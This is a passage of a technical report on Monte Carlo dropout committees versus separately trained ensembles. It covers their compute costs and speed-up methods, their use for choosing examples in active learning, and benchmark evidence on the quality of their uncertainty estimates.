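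Several things keep the saving below 75%. The input and output layers have lower dropout rates or none. In the MNIST network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, dropping a fifth of the inputs and half of the hidden units removes about 71% of the multiplications. The computer also has to copy the selected weights into a new table. In small networks, the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data, so doing less arithmetic barely shortens the run. Larger networks and batches came closer to the full saving, and training with half the units off took about as long as training a network half the size. In a deep convolutional network, batchwise dropout took less than half as long per epoch as independent dropout, even though most layers had low dropout rates, because applying independent dropout's separate masks had become a bottleneck.

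If a scoring pass really took a quarter of the compute of an ordinary pass, 50 of them would take as much as 12.5 ordinary passes, only 7.5 more than five networks need. The break-even point would move from 1.3 million inputs to 8 million, and a committee of 20 or fewer would never need more compute than the five networks. With the measured 33% saving, the break-even point moves only to about 2.1 million. Lower dropout rates help even less. At a rate of 0.1, which many users prefer, dropout removes just 19% of the multiplications.

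Graham and colleagues timed only training, and they used the full network for predictions. A scoring pass involves the same kind of multiplication, so it should also run faster. Rock, Azevedo and colleagues (2021) offer some preliminary evidence in *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications*. They removed whole channels before each convolution at a dropout rate of 0.75 and report a speed-up of up to 3.8 times. A convolution that reads a quarter of its input channels does a quarter of the multiplications, so 3.8 is close to the limit of four.

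To stay accurate at high dropout rates, however, their CIFAR-10 network needed three times as many channels as each ordinary network in the ensemble it was compared with. Tripling the channels multiplies the number of weights in most convolutions by about nine, so the single dropout network was probably larger than the three ensemble networks put together.

Newer software may bring the time dropout saves in practice closer to the theoretical saving. *Efficient Sparse Training with Structured Dropout* (2024) describes GPU routines whose running time falls in proportion to the share of values switched off.

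### Computing the lower layers once

If the first few layers have no dropout, their output for a given input is the same in every pass. The user can compute it once, save it, and repeat only the layers above. Suppose these lower layers account for a fraction f of a pass. Then T passes cost

f + T(1 − f)

ordinary passes.

In *Fast Monte Carlo Dropout and Error Correction for Radio Transmitter Classification*, Ma and Kaewell (2020) ran the part of the network before dropout once and reused its output for every pass. Their network had 16 convolutional layers, with dropout only before its last layer. The part before dropout took about 25 times as long as the part after it, so f, the earlier part's share of a full pass, is about 0.96. Fifty dropout passes then take as long as 2.9 full passes, compared with five for an ensemble, so there is no break-even point.

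The gain is smaller when dropout starts lower in the network. Rock and colleagues ran a three-member committee on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded devices, to separate people from the background in images. One ordinary prediction took 0.9 seconds. Three full dropout passes took 2.8 seconds and an ensemble of three networks took 2.7, but reusing the lower layers cut the committee's time to 1.4 seconds. By the formula, the shared layers accounted for about 72% of the work in one pass. A committee of 50 on that network would still take nearly 15 times as long as one ordinary prediction.

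Extra last layers can add little computing time. On an ARM Cortex-A72 processor, Klein's shared network with ten last layers processed a batch of 128 digit images in 7.94 milliseconds, compared with 8.17 for one small convolutional network and 81.69 for ten complete networks. But in an even smaller network, ten last layers tripled the number of multiplications. Reuse is worthwhile when most of the computation is below the first dropout layer, though the members are then less varied.

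A network can also reuse work from one mask to the next. *MC-CIM* (2021), a design for a specialised chip, keeps the sums from the previous pass, adds the contributions of units that have just switched on and subtracts those of units that have just switched off. In an example with ten units in each of two layers and 100 passes, this reduced the multiplications to about 52% of the original number. At a dropout rate of 0.5, skipping the switched-off inputs would save about as much. The method saves more at low rates, because only a fraction 2p(1 − p) of the units change between masks at a dropout rate of p, or 18% at a rate of 0.1. But it requires units that stay on to keep the same values, which happens only at the first dropout layer, because a new mask changes nearly every value in later layers.

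### Running the passes in parallel

Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes are independent, so a computer can run them all at once in what they call "constant running time". Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, reply that devices with limited resources may be unable to do so, in which case MC dropout is clearly slower than a single prediction. Both can be right, depending on how much spare capacity the processor has. A large GPU that processes one image at a time is mostly idle, so 50 copies of the image with different masks may take little longer than one. The same GPU has no spare capacity when it scores a large pool in full batches. In the H100 test, five passes took 4.8 times as long as one ordinary prediction. Small processors also have little spare capacity, and Klein's ten-network ensemble took ten times as long as a single network.

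Extra machines help an ensemble as much as they help a dropout committee. In *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026) measured how well training spreads across GPUs. For an image classifier with random weights, training time stayed almost constant as long as the number of GPUs grew with the number of samples. Sixteen samples at the same batch size did not fit in one GPU's memory. For a small MC dropout network that forecast electricity use, efficiency fell sharply beyond four GPUs, because each GPU had too little computing to do relative to the time spent on communication. Scoring requires less communication than training, so it should be easier to spread across GPUs.

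Parallel passes also conflict with the submatrix method, which needs one mask for the whole batch, because a batch of 50 copies of one image needs 50 different masks. For a large pool, the user can still use the submatrix method by running one mask at a time over full batches. For a single urgent image, running the copies together is usually better.

### Replacing the passes with a formula or a second network

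It is also possible to calculate the spread without drawing any masks. Instead of one value per unit, the computer carries a mean μ and a variance σ² through the network. Dropout with the usual rescaling leaves the mean alone and changes the variance to

(σ² + pμ²)/(1 − p).

For a unit with a fixed value of 4 and p = 0.5, this gives a variance of 16, which is correct because the unit outputs 0 half the time and 8 the other half. A weight w multiplies the mean by w and the variance by w², and the next unit adds up the results. The sum of many such terms is roughly normal, and exact formulas give the mean and variance of a ReLU unit's output for normal inputs. The calculation is approximate because it treats the units in a layer as independent, although units in deeper layers depend on the same earlier masks.

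*Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) used this approach for regression and found no significant difference from MC dropout in prediction error or log-likelihood. The approach was faster than MC dropout by a factor roughly equal to the number of passes MC dropout makes, which was 10,000 in the benchmark. Someone who would otherwise make 50 passes can expect at most a 50-fold speedup.

Klein reports speed-ups of 13 to 4,200 times on ARM processors for a similar formula, applied to networks with normally distributed weights instead of dropout. The gains were largest when the processor handled one image at a time, but much of the speed-up seems to come from the software. On the Cortex-A72, with batches of ten images, 30 sampled passes through a small network took 735 milliseconds and the formula took 0.742. An ordinary pass, compiled and tuned in the same way as the formula, took 0.186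 milliseconds, so 30 would take about 5.6. The formula is 7.5 times faster than that, and only 2.3 times faster in the same comparison for a convolutional network. A formula also gives no individual members, so the user can't count votes or calculate the joint scores that need each member's outputs.

Another option is distillation, in which the user trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the committee's average and disagreement score in a single pass. In the running example, running the committee on the 50,000 training images takes 2.5 million passes at 50 per image, and training a student of the same size takes as much compute as another 15 million. The student then saves 49 passes per input, which makes up for that compute after about 357,000 inputs. Training both the original network and the student still takes less than half the compute of training five networks. However,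 the student may learn the committee's disagreement only on the kinds of inputs it trained on, and so give a low score to an unfamiliar input on which the committee would have disagreed.

### Retraining in every round

Dropout committees have the strongest advantage in active learning, where the model is retrained after each batch of new labels. An ensemble of M networks requires M − 1 extra trainings in every round, while the user scores the pool only once between trainings.

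Take the same 50,000 images, but with only 2,000 labels at the start and 2,000 more after each round. Over ten rounds, the training sets grow from 2,000 to 20,000 images and the pool shrinks from 48,000 to 30,000. With 100 epochs per round, the costs in millions of forward passes are:

| | Dropout committee, 50 passes | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 33 | 165 |
| Scoring the pool | 19.5 | 1.95 |
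| Total | 52.5 | 167 |

The dropout committee uses less than a third as much compute as the separately trained networks, even though it uses ten times as much for scoring. It would lose this advantage only if it scored more than 2.9 million images over the ten rounds, and here it scores 390,000.

Training can also use uncertainty to decide how much weight each example gets. *Improving Detection of Rare Nodes in Hierarchical Multi-Label Learning* (2026) replaced an ensemble with dropout passes for this purpose, which cut training time by about 68% and memory use by about 66%, with some loss of accuracy.

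The committee's advantage in active learning depends on the size of the pool. In the first round, with 2,000 labels, the committee needs fewer passes than five networks only if the pool has fewer than about 53,000 images. By the tenth round the limit is about 533,000. If the pool held a million images throughout, ten rounds would take about 533 million passes with the committee and 215 million with five networks. To lower the committee's total, the user could score a random part of the pool in each round, or put dropout only near the output, which would bring the total down to about 62 million with Ma and Kaewell's ratio of 25 to 1. Continuing from the previous round's weights would shorten every training run and so reduce the committee's advantage.

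## Using disagreement to choose which examples to label

Each round of active learning takes little compute with a dropout committee, but the committee saves labels only if the examples on which its members disagree improve the network more than randomly chosen ones. Ducoffe and Precioso compared the two on handwritten digits, and other researchers have since done the same with photographs, medical images, text and physics models. The committee usually beats random choice. It has done worse than random choice when a user picked many similar examples at once, and when its members kept disagreeing about examples like those already labelled.

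### The query-by-dropout-committee loop

Ducoffe and Precioso called their method query by dropout committee. Each round has seven steps:

1. Train the full network on the labelled examples, and stop when its error on a separate validation set stops falling.
2. Draw the committee by applying a few batchwise dropout masks to the trained network.
3. Retrain each member's last layer on the labelled examples, with its other weights frozen.
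4. Take a random subset of the unlabelled pool and run every member on it.
5. For each example, count the members that disagree with the majority, and rank the examples by this count.
6. Ask people to label the highest-ranked examples, enough to fill one training batch, and move them to the labelled set.
7. Go back to step 1 and retrain the full network.

Gammelsæter's version added one example per round. Ducoffe and Precioso added a batch per round, partly because GPUs train more efficiently that way. They also tried to save time by not retraining the full network, but the network then overfitted.

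### The MNIST test

The full network had two convolutional layers, with 20 and 40 filters, and two fully connected layers of 100 units. The committee had three members, drawn at a dropout rate of 0.5. Ducoffe and Precioso started with 2,000 random images from a training set of 50,000 and added 200 per round. They ran the experiment with five random seeds and compared choosing images by committee with choosing them at random under the same settings.

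| Training images | Mean test error | Best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30%, chosen by the committee | 1.10% | 0.99% |
| Under 30%, chosen by the committee, with dropout in training | 1.53% | 1.52% |
| Under 30%, chosen at random | 2.13% | 1.78% |
| All 50,000 | 1.38% | not given |

The committee's choices roughly halved the error compared with random choice, with about 100 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images. They were worse than random choice only in the first few rounds, when some of the five networks lost accuracy. Ducoffe and Precioso suspect that the committee had picked outliers. With dropout in training, the committee's choices became useful only after about 30 batches.

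The network trained on all 50,000 images made more errors than the one trained on fewer than 15,000 of them, even though the full set includes every image the committee chose. The training settings probably didn't suit the full set, and Ducoffe and Precioso note that a comparable published network reached an error rate of 0.95%. The random baseline also looks weak. Gal and colleagues later reached 1.64% with a similar network and only 1,000 chosen images, plus 5,000 for validation, while Ducoffe and Precioso's random choice gave 2.13% with many times more training images. Better training might therefore have narrowed the gap between the committee and random choice.

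The 30% figure also excludes the 10,000 labelled images in the validation set, which were used to determine when to stop training. If they are included, the method used about 40% of the available labels.

Training on fewer images could make a network easier to fool, so Ducoffe and Precioso tested it on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's loss. With 1,000 test images and ε = 0.1, they found 4% more adversarial examples for the network trained on the committee's choices than for the network trained on everything. They consider this increase modest for a network trained on only 30% of the images. They didn't compare this network with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen images, so the increase could come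 from the committee's choices or from having less data.

### Comparing scores on digits and skin lesions

Gal and colleagues compared several scores on MNIST with a validation set of only 100 images, which is more realistic when labels are scarce. They started with 20 labelled images and added the ten highest-scoring ones in each of 100 rounds. Averaged over three runs, these are the numbers of images they had to add:

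| Score | To reach 10% error | To reach 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio, from probabilities | 120 | 295 |
| Mutual information | 145 | 335 |
| Predictive entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Standard deviation of the class probabilities | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

On MNIST, choosing examples by variation ratio, predictive entropy or mutual information took less than half as many labels as random choice to reach 5% error. Of these three scores, only mutual information measures disagreement, which it does by subtracting noise from the total uncertainty. MNIST digits are mostly unambiguous, so there was little noise to subtract. Standard deviation also measures disagreement, but it did much worse than the other three.

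Gal and colleagues also calculated the scores from a single pass with dropout off, and accuracy fell. This comparison means little for mutual information, which is always zero for a single fixed network. For the other two scores, it suggests that multiple dropout passes helped. But the dropout version also averaged its passes when making predictions, so some of its higher accuracy may come from that averaging rather than from choosing better examples to label.

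Their second test used 900 photographs of skin lesions, of which 173 were malignant. They took VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on 100 labelled lesions, adding 100 more per round. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. On both random test splits, choosing images by mutual information reached a higher AUC sooner than choosing at random and found more of the malignant lesions. Variation ratio, the best score on MNIST, gave every image in the pool the same value, so it could not guide the choice.

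After four rounds, the network trained on the lesions chosen by mutual information also beat a network trained on the entire pool, which had an AUC of 0.71 on one split and 0.75 on the other. Gal and colleagues suggest that choosing lesions by mutual information avoided noisy examples, such as similar lesions with conflicting diagnoses. A similar effect may have contributed to Ducoffe and Precioso's full-data result, though MNIST has far fewer ambiguous cases. The lesion results are encouraging but imprecise, because each split had only 200 test images.

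### Text and physics models

Someone who uses active learning on a new task gets only one attempt, because they spend the labelling budget before they can compare methods. Siddhant and Lipton (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, therefore looked for a method that works reliably without tuning. They ran more than 40 experiments, three times each, on three kinds of task: classifying sentences, finding names in text, and labelling who did what to whom. Each run started with labels for 2% of the data, added another 2% per round and stopped at 50%. They chose the training settings using only the first 2%, since a real user would have no other labels at the start.

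Their dropout score was the variation ratio from votes, although they called it BALD. It beat random choice in every combination of task, dataset and model. It also consistently beat the usual method of choosing the examples with the least confident predictions, though only slightly in a few cases. It reduced labelling most in finding names, where labelling 20% of the words gave 98% to 99% of the performance available from the full dataset. Random choice needed 50% for a comparable result.

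A dropout pass counted as agreeing on a sentence only if it matched the most common answer on every word, so longer sentences were more likely to produce disagreement and be chosen. Siddhant and Lipton measured the labelling budget in words instead of sentences, so choosing longer sentences didn't give the committee more labelled words.

In physics, labelling an example can require a simulation that takes a lot of computation. *Constraining the Parameters of High-Dimensional Models with Active Learning* (Caron, Heskes and colleagues, 2019) studied a theory of undiscovered particles that has 19 adjustable numbers. Some settings conflict with measurements from the ATLAS experiment at CERN, and the task was to find the boundary between these settings and the allowed ones. The researchers trained a network with a dropout rate of 0.2 on 10,000 random points. They then repeatedly generated new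 candidates and labelled the 2,500 whose average prediction was closest to even odds. Random sampling needed three to four times as many labelled points to reach the same accuracy, and this held across seven runs.

The conditions favoured the committee. Running the real simulations would have taken too much computation, so a second neural network with a similar design supplied the labels. These labels had no noise, and the first network could easily learn the kind of boundary they defined.

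Caron and colleagues also measured when active learning saves time despite its extra computation, using a random forest (a committee of decision trees) instead of the dropout network. When each label took a millisecond to obtain, active learning reached the target accuracy about four times as fast as random sampling. At a tenth of a millisecond it had no advantage, because choosing the points took as long as labelling more of them. The labelling time above which active learning is faster depends on the hardware and on training time, which is longer for a neural network.

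### Comparisons with separately trained networks

In 2018, Beluch, Genewein and colleagues, in *The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification*, compared 25 dropout passes with an ensemble of five networks. Their main test used DenseNet, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They started with 500 labelled images and added 2,000 per round from a random subset of the pool. The ensemble and the dropout committee both used the variation ratio from votes, while a single ordinary network used the entropy of its softmax output. These are the average numbers of labels needed over five runs:

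| Target accuracy and method of choice | Five networks | Dropout, 25 passes | One network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, highest scores | 4,718 | 6,255 | 6,711 |
| 80%, random | 6,032 | 7,470 | 7,661 |
| 85%, highest scores | 7,053 | 9,888 | 9,959 |
| 85%, random | 9,613 | 13,248 | 13,300 |

The ensemble needed about 2,800 fewer labels than the dropout committee to reach 85% accuracy. Much of this difference arises because the ensemble is more accurate whatever images it is trained on. Even with random images, it needed fewer labels than the dropout committee did with chosen ones. For each model, labeling the highest-scoring images instead of random ones reduced the number of labels needed, by 27% for the ensemble and 25% for both the dropout committee and the single network.

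On this dataset, the softmax entropy from one pass of the single network worked about as well for choosing examples as votes from 25 dropout passes. The dropout committee saved somewhat more labels than the single network at 80% accuracy, but the two were level at 85%. To reach 87.5%, the committee needed 13,388 labels and the single network 12,453. On MNIST, the dropout committee did better. After the first few rounds, its accuracy averaged 3.98 percentage points above that of random choice, compared with 3.96 for the ensemble and 2.87 for the single network.

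Beluch and colleagues tested whether the ensemble's advantage came from choosing better images or making better predictions by swapping the selected images between methods, using a smaller network on CIFAR-10. A dropout network trained on the ensemble's choices did almost as well as the ensemble, while an ensemble trained on the dropout committee's choices did only slightly better than the dropout network. The ensemble's choices were therefore better for this smaller network, although the overall differences between methods were small.

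They also changed one feature of the ensemble at a time to find out why it chose better:

- Showing all five networks the training images in the same order made almost no difference.
- Starting all five from the same random weights clearly reduced accuracy, though not enough to explain the whole gap.
- Shrinking each network to the average size of a dropout member brought the ensemble down to about the dropout committee's level.

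Network size matters, but when Beluch and colleagues enlarged the dropout network until each member had as many active units as a full network, the benefit was negligible. Adding passes didn't close the gap either, since three separate networks still chose better examples than a much larger number of dropout passes. Shared weights are therefore probably part of the problem.

Pop and Fulop (2018), in *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, attribute the weakness to mode collapse, meaning that the dropout distribution covers only one region of the posterior and misses other sets of weights that fit the data equally well. The passes can still give different answers. As evidence, they report that a dropout committee chose very uneven numbers of each digit on MNIST, most noticeably in the first 100 images.

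A committee might reasonably select more examples of difficult digits, so Pop and Fulop checked whether the digits selected more often were difficult. They trained a network on all 60,000 images and used it to rank the test images by uncertainty. The digits selected more often didn't rank especially high. The network trained on the committee's selections was also no better at recognising those digits.

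Pop and Fulop trained three dropout networks from different starting weights and pooled 100 passes from each. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the pooled networks learned faster than three networks without dropout, which in turn learned faster than a single dropout network. Dropout can therefore improve a small ensemble, but training three networks in every round removes most of the saving in compute.

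### A regression task on which random choice did better

Foong and colleagues tested whether the lack of uncertainty between data points, which they had proved for networks with one hidden layer, affects active learning in practice. They used a dataset of 11,934 measurements from a ship's propulsion system, with 14 inputs each. They deliberately chose a hard case: they had already seen active learning fail on this dataset, and its inputs vary mostly along one direction, so many points lie between others.

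The experiment compared the dropout network with the matching Gaussian process. Each run started with five random points and added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the point with the highest variance. The table gives the typical test error, averaged over 20 runs, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores about 1.

| Hidden layers | Dropout, highest variance | Dropout, random | Gaussian process, highest variance | Gaussian process, random |
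|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Choosing examples by the committee's disagreement tripled the error with one hidden layer. Deeper networks avoided this, but the best result, with three layers, was an improvement of about 10%. The Gaussian process cut its error by about two-thirds at every depth, so the data did contain points worth choosing.

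The points form clusters, and the one-layer dropout committee never sampled from many of them. The theorem alone doesn't explain this, because the committee did sometimes choose points near the centre of the data. Foong and colleagues found that the committee's variance failed to fall at clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept choosing points from them and used up the labelling budget. Osband and colleagues had already proved that a dropout committee's spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Users can detect this problem by checking whether the variance at newly labelled points falls after retraining.

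### Why the highest scores are often near-duplicates

The propulsion test added one point at a time, but most users label a batch per round to avoid retraining after every label. Two nearly identical images get nearly the same prediction from each member, and so nearly the same score. If one ranks at the top, the other ranks just below it, and both go into the batch. Labelling the first and retraining would make a label for the second unnecessary, but the user picks the whole batch before retraining. This may also explain some of the uneven mix of digits that Pop and Fulop observed, since they added ten images at a time.

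Kirsch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a training set containing three copies of every MNIST image, with a little random noise added to make the copies differ. Adding the ten images with the highest mutual information scores each round gave lower accuracy than adding ten at random. The method can also fail without duplicated images. On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits, it failed to beat random choice even with batches of five, and it selected too few examples of some classes.

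BatchBALD avoids this by applying the mutual information score to the batch as a whole:

I(y₁, …, yₙ) = H(y₁, …, yₙ) − (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ H(pₜ(yᵢ)).

The first term is the entropy of the averaged joint probabilities, and the second is the members' own uncertainty, added up over the images.

Suppose a committee has four members and the pool contains two copies of image X and one image Y. On X, members 1 and 2 are certain of a cat, while 3 and 4 are certain of a dog. On Y, members 1 and 3 give "cat" a probability of 0.9, while 2 and 4 give it 0.1. In bits, the scores are:

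| Images | Sum of separate scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| X and its copy | 2 | 1 |
| X and Y | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Ranking examples by their separate scores selects both copies of X. The joint score is higher for X and Y, because committee members that agree on X disagree on Y. Any joint score requires applying the same set of dropout masks to every example in the batch.

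Comparing every possible batch would take too long, so BatchBALD builds one greedily, starting with the highest-scoring image and then repeatedly adding whichever image raises the joint score most until the batch is full. An image adds less to the joint score the more images the batch already contains, and this property guarantees that the greedy batch reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

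A more serious difficulty is the number of label combinations, which reaches 10 billion for a batch of ten images with ten possible classes each. Kirsch and colleagues calculated the joint entropy exactly for about the first four images in a batch and estimated it after that from 10,000 sampled combinations. In *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023) proposed an approximation that needs less computation for large batches.

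The number of members also limits the size of a useful batch. The labels can at most identify which of T equally likely members is right, so the joint score can't exceed log₂ T bits, which is 3.3 bits for ten members and 6.6 for 100. Once the first few images bring the score close to this limit, the rest add almost nothing and their ranking is mostly noise. On MNIST with 100 passes, BatchBALD did about equally well with batches of five and ten but slightly worse with 40. Kirsch and colleagues suspect estimation noise, and the limit on the joint score is another possible cause.

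In their tests on MNIST with batches of ten, the median run needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy with joint scoring and 250 with separate scoring. Joint scoring came close to matching the results of choosing one image at a time, and took far less time in total. On the tripled MNIST data, the duplicates did no visible harm. On EMNIST, BatchBALD beat both random choice and separate scoring. Kirsch and colleagues warn that neither kind of score suits a task in which some classes are much more common than others at test time, because both are meant to help the model learn about all classes.

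A simpler remedy is to score only a random part of the pool, as Ducoffe and Precioso did. Caron and colleagues found that an intermediate number of candidates works best. If there are too few, some of the selected points are uninformative, and if there are too many, the selected points can crowd into one part of the boundary.

### Pretrained models

Most of these networks were trained from scratch on a few hundred or a few thousand labels. Today users more often start from a large pretrained model, which may already separate the classes well and so benefit less from a good choice of examples. Early tests with pretrained networks were favourable. Mutual information beat random choice on skin lesions, and Kirsch and colleagues found that joint scoring also helps a pretrained VGG-16. On CINIC-10, a large set of small photographs, the network reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels under joint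 scoring and needed 1,330 under separate scoring.

Direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 is scarce, and recent comparisons on the standard datasets give mixed results. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) reports that mutual information from dropout clearly beat random choice on movie reviews but only slightly on EMNIST. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) includes mutual information and BatchBALD in its comparisons on six image datasets, but its main experiments deliberately leave out self-supervised training, the usual way to pretrain a model without labels.

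Methods that start from pretrained image models tend to apply dropout only to those models' features. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) puts two dropout layers, both at a rate of 0.5, in a small classifier on top of DINO, a pretrained vision transformer. *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (2024) proposes DropQuery, which applies three random masks to each image's features and selects candidates based on how the predictions change. It then clusters the candidates and labels the one nearest the centre of each cluster, which prevents near-duplicates without having to score images jointly. Both designs apply dropout near the output, so they need little computation but produce committees with limited variety.

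*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection in a related problem, preference tuning, where a language model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Choosing prompts by entropy and then filtering the pairs of answers gave little or no benefit over random choice, which the paper attributes partly to how much the models had already learned. It tested only this selection method, without dropout, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the result is a reason to include random choice in any comparison but not evidence against dropout committees in particular.

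Fine-tuning also improves accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for uncertainty in fine-tuned language and vision-language models that includes dropout, deep ensembles and an active learning task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning on the training set raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On a task about logic circuits, it raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%. No method of choosing examples can gain much on ARC-Challenge, because even the full set of labels adds 0.6 percentage points. Before building a committee, a user can fine-tune on a small random sample to check whether accuracy rises.

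## Choosing between a dropout committee and separately trained networks

A dropout committee usually needs less compute than several separately trained networks when the user retrains often, so separate training is worthwhile only if the networks' predictions disagree more usefully than the committee's. On image tasks they usually do, because each training run ends in a different solution. On some smooth engineering problems, separate runs end in nearly the same solution, and dropout has given wider, safer error bars.

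### Shared weights and shared solutions

Two members of a dropout committee have many weights in common, while separately trained networks share none. At a dropout rate of p, an average of (1 − p)² of one member's weights between two dropout layers also belong to the other member, which is 25% at p = 0.5 and 81% at p = 0.1. Even the weights they don't share come from the same training run, which fitted all the weights to work together.

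Training can end in many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, and the random starting weights largely determine which one it reaches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how much these solutions differ. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then made variants of each trained network in four ways, including dropout at randomly chosen rates. They then calculated the fraction of test images that any two networks labeled differently.

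The weights from separate runs were almost unrelated, but that alone doesn't prove that the networks behave differently, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. The predictions were better evidence, and they differed much more between networks from separate runs than between variants of one network, which predicted much the same labels even when their weights had moved far apart.

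Committee members also need to be accurate, because a badly damaged network will disagree with the others simply by making many mistakes. Fort and colleagues therefore compared disagreement at each level of accuracy and calculated two reference curves. The first assumes that a variant differs from the original network only through random changes to its predicted labels. If the original is a ten-class network with 90% accuracy, changing its predictions on 11% of images gives a variant with 80% accuracy. The second curve assumes that the two networks make their mistakes independently, in which case both can be 90% accurate and still disagree on 19% of images.

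Separately trained networks combined accuracy and disagreement better than dropout or any other variant, and their advantage grew as tasks got harder and networks more powerful. They still disagreed less than networks with independent mistakes would, so separate training doesn't remove all shared errors. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to dropout because Fort and colleagues mention training with dropout only for their two smallest networks, and random masks can harm the predictions of a network trained without them.

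### Early benchmarks and drifting test data

The first large comparison gave a mixed result. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on the ten regression datasets that Gal and Ghahramani had used, and compared them with the published dropout results. The ensemble had the better log-likelihood on eight datasets, but dropout had the lower prediction error on eight. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. Four of the datasets show the range:

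| Dataset | Error, dropout | Error, five networks | Log-likelihood, dropout | Log-likelihood, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 2.97 | 3.28 | −2.46 | −2.41 |
| Energy use of buildings | 1.66 | 2.09 | −1.99 | −1.38 |
| Ship propulsion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.80 | 5.63 |
| Wine quality | 0.62 | 0.64 | −0.93 | −0.94 |

Better noise estimates could explain much of the ensemble's lead in log-likelihood. Each of its networks predicted a noise variance for every input, while the dropout method added the same constant for all inputs. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of separate training.

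The ensemble's advantage was clearer in classification. On MNIST digits, it was more accurate and better calibrated than a dropout committee with the same number of members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then tested both methods on images of letters, for which every available label was wrong. As they added members, the ensemble's predictive entropy rose much faster than the dropout committee's, and the committee remained highly confident about some letters. When they mixed digits with letters and kept only the confident predictions, the ensemble was much more reliable than the dropout committee, whose accuracy was low even at high confidence.

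Test data can also drift gradually, for example as a camera lens gets dirtier. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large benchmark of how such shifts affect accuracy and calibration in classification. One of its test sets, CIFAR-10-C, contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 19 types of corruption at five intensities. Fort and colleagues describe the benchmark as showing that ensembles tend to beat approximate Bayesian networks, a group that includes MC dropout, on both accuracy and uncertainty, particularly under shift.

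Fort and colleagues' own tests on the corrupted photographs suggest why. They drew five members by each method and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their predictions. Separately trained networks had the highest divergence, and the gap widened as the corruption got worse. Divergence matters because averaging reduces confidence only when the members disagree. If five members each give a 99% probability that an image shows a cat, the average is also 99%, but it falls to about 60% if two of them instead give a 99% probability that it shows a dog.

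### The 2026 crash-simulation study

Chavare's comparison on simulated crashes of a bumper beam gave a different result. The networks predicted how far the beam deforms, given the thicknesses of its two steel parts. For five simulations held out of training, Chavare checked the predicted displacement of one point on the beam at 101 moments. The error bars extended two standard deviations either side of the average prediction, so a well-calibrated method's error bars should contain the true displacement about 95% of the time.

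The dropout network learned its own rates through concrete dropout, which replaces the on-off switch for each unit with a smooth approximation:

z = sigmoid([ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(u/(1 − u))]/s).

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, s is a small constant, and the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. z is close to 1 with probability p, which turns the unit almost off, and is close to 0 otherwise. Because z changes smoothly with p, training can adjust p along with the weights. The 25 rates all started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143.

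The rates still depended on a setting that Chavare chose by hand. The training loss included 0.001 times the sum of p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) over the dropout layers. That term is lowest at p = 0.5, so it pushes the rates up, while the prediction error limits how far they rise. A larger multiplier would probably have produced higher rates and wider error bars.

The dropout committee covered the true displacement at every moment in all five tests. The ten-network ensemble covered it only 42% of the time, but its networks had an average error of 2.89%, against 4.50% for the dropout network with dropout off. Averaging the ten predictions can't give a larger error than 2.89% and may give a smaller one. The individual tests, in order of the thickness of one part, show how the two methods differed:

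| Thickness | Dropout band width | Dropout coverage | Ensemble band width | Ensemble coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 mm | 14.5 mm | 100% | 2.4 mm | 5% |
| 2.00 mm | 14.3 mm | 100% | 3.7 mm | 6% |
| 2.62 mm | 15.3 mm | 100% | 10.0 mm | 65% |
| 2.77 mm | 14.1 mm | 100% | 11.1 mm | 67% |
| 2.79 mm | 12.6 mm | 100% | 11.1 mm | 67% |

In the two tests with thinner steel, nine of the ten networks agreed almost perfectly and were wrong in the same direction. No measure of disagreement can reveal an error that all the members share. The dropout bands covered that error, but they were about equally wide in every test, so this doesn't show that they detected it.

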